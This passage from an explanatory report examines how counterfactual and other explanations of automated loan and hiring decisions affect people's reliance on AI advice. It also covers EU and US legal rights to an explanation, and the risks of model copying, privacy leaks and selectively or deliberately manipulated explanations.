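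Counterfactual explanations raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of 4, and neither of the other explanations produced a significant improvement. Most of the gain came from people who believed the AI was 63 percent accurate, whose average rose from 2.39 to 2.84. Chae and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a system read its explanations more critically. Participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals and most satisfied with if-then rules.

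The figures for the group that improved most are inconsistent. After the explanation, its members reportedly averaged 2.84 correct decisions and 3.48 agreements with the AI, which add up to 6.32. But with two right and two wrong predictions, the total can't exceed six. Agreeing with a right prediction adds two to the total, because it is also a correct decision, and a wrong prediction adds one whether the person agrees or not. At least one of the reported averages must therefore be wrong.

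People may also have improved simply because they reconsidered their decisions, and the experiment can't rule this out because no group reconsidered without an explanation. In the group that believed the AI was less accurate, people who saw a list of features improved by 0.32, which was not significant but is not far from the 0.45 for counterfactuals. The result is encouraging for counterfactuals, but I would not choose an explanation for loan officers based on it.

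Evidence from working professionals is mixed. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Chew in which clinical experts and laypeople followed wrong AI assessments of a physical condition less often when shown counterfactuals than when shown feature-based explanations. They also cite interviews by Yacoby and colleagues with judges who used counterfactuals to assess risk before trial. The judges misinterpreted the counterfactuals at first, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

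Other kinds of explanation can improve people's reliance on AI advice overall without reducing over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. People followed right advice more often when they had explanations, but they overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, which was not a significant difference.

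*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) raises a similar concern about citations. A doctor may trust advice because it cites a source, without checking whether the source supports it. A counterfactual could have the same effect. "The model would have rejected this loan if the income had been 5 percent lower" sounds like careful analysis, even if the model has misread the application.

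Counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer, may work better if people don't see them too often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested them. When the system showed them only at moments of high user trust, over-reliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23 percent and final decisions became 8 to 20 percent more accurate. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting trusting users did worse than with no counter-explanations. People may stop reading them closely, much as programmers approve more dangerous commands after many permission prompts.

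### Evidence for and against each option

Counter-explanations still start from the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that a system need not recommend anything. In his "evaluative AI", the professional chooses which options to consider, and the system presents evidence for and against each one. It can also filter out unlikely options. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for influenza.

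Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this proposal on 302 online participants. They had to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features. The system measured how strongly each feature supported a price category by its weight of evidence,

weight = log [P(feature | this category) / P(feature | the other categories)].

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20 percent of the others. The weight of excellent construction is then log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price, and a weight of zero means the feature makes no difference.

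One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the category the AI had chosen. The third saw the evidence for all three categories and no recommendation. Each person judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about six of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, category hidden | Evidence for every category |
|---|---|---|---|
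| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Chose another answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Someone who is 80 percent sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Lower scores are better, so confidence helps only when the person is right. The group with evidence for every category scored significantly better than the other two and took no longer.

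The benefit of showing all the evidence instead of a recommendation depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing all the evidence reduced over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 6.6. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, and found the right answer every time they avoided a wrong one, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. Above that accuracy, people would make more correct choices if they saw the recommendation. Testing with an AI that is wrong on half of the houses therefore particularly favors withholding recommendations.

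Evidence also doesn't protect people when it is misleading. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up experiment where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all three price categories chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did not find the same benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four workers, from a pool of 20, earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. The AI would have been right about 15 of the 20 workers. One group worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence or both. The evaluative group had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

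The average Brier score was 0.173 with only a recommendation, 0.185 with only the evidence, 0.201 with both, 0.200 without help and 0.230 in the evaluative group. These differences were not significant, so the experiment does not show that the buttons did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. People in the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per worker, compared with 41 for people without help.

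Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group looked at the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without help mentioned three characteristics on average, and those in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to the AI, which Miller's proposal aims to prevent.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, while Kornowicz showed it only when people asked, which is closer to Miller's proposal. Kornowicz's participants had to weigh 20 characteristics instead of six, and their AI was right more often. Le and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so their experiment can't show whether people did better with the evidence than they would have alone. Miller intended his framework for experts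 who make important decisions, and neither experiment tested it on them.

### Why the results differ

Counterfactual explanations can have opposite effects because people use them for different tasks. A rejected applicant uses the counterfactual as advice, so following it closely is a mistake if it recommends a slow route, as it did for some of the internship students. A clinician already has the AI's assessment and uses the counterfactual to see what would change it. If a trivial difference in how a patient moves would reverse the assessment, the clinician has a reason to doubt it. This may be why Upadhyay and colleagues found that people relied too much on counterfactuals, while Lee and Chew found that counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong assessments.

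Results also depend on what information people have that the system lacks. The career counsellors could improve on the hiring model's advice because they could see a timetable that the model had never received. In the experiments on house prices and incomes, participants had no inside knowledge of the particular house or worker, so they could do better than the AI only by weighing the facts better or drawing on general experience. Those results are therefore a poor guide to the decisions of a loan officer who has interviewed the applicant. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend that every test of recourse include relevant facts that the algorithm lacks.

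The ranking of explanations can reverse depending on which outcome researchers measure. Reason codes led to faster plans but were unpopular, and the counterfactuals in the loan experiment improved decisions but satisfied people least. In the alien game, players rated all the types of feedback about equally, though the types had very different effects on their packs. Even decision accuracy may be too narrow a measure for professionals. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task miss some of the ways clinicians benefit from AI. For example, a doctor might reject a prediction of sepsis but order a blood test because of it. Researchers who recorded only whether she agreed would count the prediction as useless.

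None of the experiments with reported payments made participants live with the consequences of their decisions, but several paid for good performance.

| Experiment | Basic payment | Reward for doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | $4 to $4.50 | Up to 5 cents per successful two-semester plan |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | $4 | Up to $2 |
| Röber and colleagues | £1.50 | A better chance of winning a £50 gift card |
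| Kuhl and colleagues | £4 | £1 for the three best players in each group |
| Le and colleagues | £4 | £2 for at least 9 correct answers out of 12 |
| Kornowicz | £3 | Up to £6 |

Kornowicz offered the most per decision, up to £1.50 for each worker, to make the choices feel important, but more than a third of the evaluative group still skipped some of the evidence. The career counsellors could add a third semester with a click, and no student had to pay the extra rent. People might read more carefully if a mistake could make them lose their home or harm a patient, but they might also be more anxious and follow the system to avoid blame.

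## Deciding what to disclose

Researchers decide which explanation people see in an experiment, but in practice the bank decides. It often has reasons to reveal less than an applicant would like, though the law sets a minimum that it must disclose.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had led the phone company to refuse her.

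The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a firm actually applied to a person's data. The main purpose is to let the person contest the decision, so they must be able to understand the reasons for it.

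An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to hand over its formula, CK's value for each factor and a year's worth of other scores. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. It added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

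The judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, but it does not approve every counterfactual. It also requires that the person can understand which of her personal data the firm used. "We would have approved you with an income of $60,000" leaves out that the bank also looked at savings. A safer answer would list all the data used and show the effect of changing several of them. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that explaining the effect of such changes "could in particular be appropriate", and notes that the national court still has to decide the case.

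The expert's list of CK's data included her date of birth, address and sex, so a firm that told her only about changes she could make might leave out her best grounds for a challenge.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

When a loan officer uses a model's score but makes the decision herself, the GDPR right doesn't apply, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can. The current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

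A counterfactual about the model's score would not be enough if the loan officer also relied on something else. If she refused the loan partly because of a note from the interview, the applicant would also need to know about the note and how much she relied on the score.

The start date of this right is less clear. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, include those used for credit assessment and employment. Article 86 is in a chapter that the postponement does not cover, so going by its wording, it has applied since August 2026.

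A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. It could also cite a transitional provision that exempts systems in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this provision could exempt every credit model in use today. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 therefore has a much stronger case under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

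Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, because both laws use the word and both rights are meant to help people act on the information. This is plausible, but the Court was interpreting only the GDPR. BEUC also wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked, which Article 86 does not require.

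### Principal reasons in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't give as its reason only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough.

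The commentary allows different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer. Take the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10, in thousands of dollars, under the formula

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4.

Suppose people who only just passed had an average income of 56 and savings of 12, while the averages for all applicants were 48 and 20.

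| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on savings | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 0.8 | 0.2 | Income |
| All applicants | 0.4 | 1.0 | Savings |

Both answers are honest, but they would lead her to work on different things.

A counterfactual does not automatically satisfy this rule. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if it is a factor the applicant cannot change, but a search for actionable changes is designed to exclude such factors. A US lender that offers a counterfactual should therefore add it to the reasons instead of replacing them.

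The European and American rules both concern the decision already made. Neither requires the bank to say what will happen if the applicant changes something and applies again.

### Why a bank might hold back detail

One reason is to prevent gaming. Another is that explanations can reveal the model itself. Suppose a bank tells the applicant that she could have qualified with an income of 60 and savings of 10, or with an income of 40 and savings of 20. Both plans lie exactly on the line

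income + 2 × savings = 80.

If she knows that the model is linear and uses only these two features, she now has the bank's whole rule. Recovering a linear model with 20 features would take 20 suitable points, which a competitor could collect by submitting invented applications.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how easy it can be to copy a model by attacking online services that sell access to models' predictions. They made an exact copy of one model, a decision tree trained on German credit data, with 1,150 queries in less than 11 minutes. The service reported the model's confidence in each answer, which gave them more information than a plain yes or no. Larger and more complicated models can take far more queries to copy, but an interactive loan tool that displays exact scores reveals the same kind of information.

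The bank can slow copying by requiring people to log in, rounding the scores and limiting the number of queries. The limit need not affect honest users much, since people who used sliders in the laboratory experiment made only about 124 requests each. With a limit of 200 a day, a copier with one account would need six days to make 1,150 queries. Someone with many accounts would be faster, so the bank would also have to look for accounts that behave alike.

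Copying a model can also serve the public. A consumer group could pool its members' explanations to reconstruct enough of the model to test it for discrimination.

Explanations can also expose the people whose records trained the model. Some methods use a real customer as the counterfactual: "a customer like you, with these details, got the loan." Anyone who recognises that customer from their age, job and town also learns their income and savings. A bank can avoid this by showing only profiles that many customers share.

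A less obvious risk is that a model's outputs can help someone guess whose records it was trained on, because models often fit those records more closely than new ones. Someone who already has a person's details can enter them and look for signs of a close fit, such as an unusually confident prediction. If the bank trained the model only on customers who had fallen behind on payments, a correct guess would reveal that the person was one of them.

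Companies may also call the model a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that wants to protect such information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the applicant can see. She may still not see the formula.

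### Selective and manipulated explanations

A bank that discloses a lot can still mislead people by choosing what to disclose. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. In the closest counterfactual, the applicant is five to ten years younger and the bank approves the loan. The bank would also have approved it if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. A tool that looks for actionable changes will show only the changes in debt and income.

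This gives the applicant a plan but hides the best grounds for a complaint. In the United States, Regulation B forbids credit scoring systems from counting age against applicants aged 62 or over, so the missing explanation could be evidence that the bank broke the law.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare choosing which counterfactual to disclose with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want. A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision. A bank can give the applicant the one that suits the bank and show a regulator a different one, without making a false statement. They also argue that advice shifts responsibility to the applicant. In the same way, after a fire in a flat built with illegal, flammable materials, a landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that it would not have spread if they had owned no furniture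 and installed fountains along the walls.

They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, even when this means naming things nobody can change, but they offer no concrete method for finding the core reasons. An applicant told only about age also has nothing to try next, although knowing that one option is unavailable can save wasted effort. The bank can avoid the choice by giving both the main reason and a possible plan, clearly labelled as separate.

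Deliberate tampering is a separate problem. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how it can be done. Many searches start from the applicant's record and move step by step towards approval, so a small difference at the start can lead to a very different result. Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit this. For ordinary records, the search recommended similarly difficult changes to two groups. When they made a small, specific alteration to the favoured group's records, the search found changes that were up to 20 times easier, in tests on data about loans and violent crime.

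A dishonest bank could make that alteration before generating advice for the customers it prefers. An auditor who tested the original records would see equal treatment. The experiments show that someone could build such a model, but they don't show that any lender has. Auditors can make the trick harder by starting the search from several random points or using a different search method. For a linear model, they can use the integer program described earlier, which finds the easiest permitted change regardless of the starting point.

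A decision maker can also steer people without tampering. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2020) openly choose the decision rules and explanations that benefit the decision maker most once people respond. This can help both sides if it leads applicants to become better borrowers. But a bank also benefits from deposits, so it might recommend saving 10 more to an applicant who could more easily earn 20 more. Either change would work, but she would not know that the bank had left out the easier one.

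It helps if applicants can say how hard each change would be for them and the bank uses their answers. The bank could also publish its rule for choosing plans and keep a record of the ones it rejected. A regulator could then check whether the recommended plans were the easiest for applicants or the most profitable for the bank.

### Three disclosures for one refused applicant

Suppose the bank missed one of the applicant's accounts, and her savings are really 20 instead of 10. Her correct score is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the bank should have approved her. Whether she discovers the mistake depends partly on what the bank discloses.

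| | Reason codes | One counterfactual | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she sees | "Income" and "savings" | "We would have approved you with an income of 60" | Her recorded figures and the decision for other values |
| What it reveals about the model | Two factors that counted, but no amounts | One point at which the decision changes | Possibly the whole rule |
| What it helps her contest | The figures for both factors, and their use | The income figure, and the income required | Any figure or rule that the tool displays |
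| Promise about a later application | None | None, though it may sound like one | None, unless the bank commits itself to a plan |

The reason codes give her cause to ask what figure the bank has for her savings. The counterfactual does not mention savings, so she might spend a year trying to get a raise she does not need. With the tool, she would probably spot the mistake at once. In the EU, she also has a separate right to see her personal data, but she has to think to ask for it.

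Of the three, the tool is the most useful for contesting the decision, but only if it shows everything the model uses. If it hides age because nobody can change it, the applicant could try hundreds of combinations without learning that age counted against her. The tool should therefore show features she cannot change, even if it never recommends changing them. Showing more features also reveals more of the model, so a more complete tool increases the bank's need for limits on copying the model.

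She can't learn from any of the three what will happen next year. The bank could add a commitment: "If you apply by 31 December 2027 with an income of at least 60 and savings of at least 10, we will approve this loan, even if we have changed our model." She would then know which figures to keep steady, how long she has, and that the bank bears the risk of retraining the model.

Such a promise could cost the bank money. König and colleagues showed that the advice itself can cause a retrained model to reject the people who followed it. At present, those applicants lose out. If the bank had to honour its advice, it would have a stronger reason to recommend changes that make people better able to repay. It could limit its losses with an expiry date or a maximum number of loans, as long as it told applicants about these limits.

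A bank that won't commit itself can still give a forecast, such as what share of the people who followed similar advice last year then got a loan. It should put this next to the plan, with a warning that its criteria may change.
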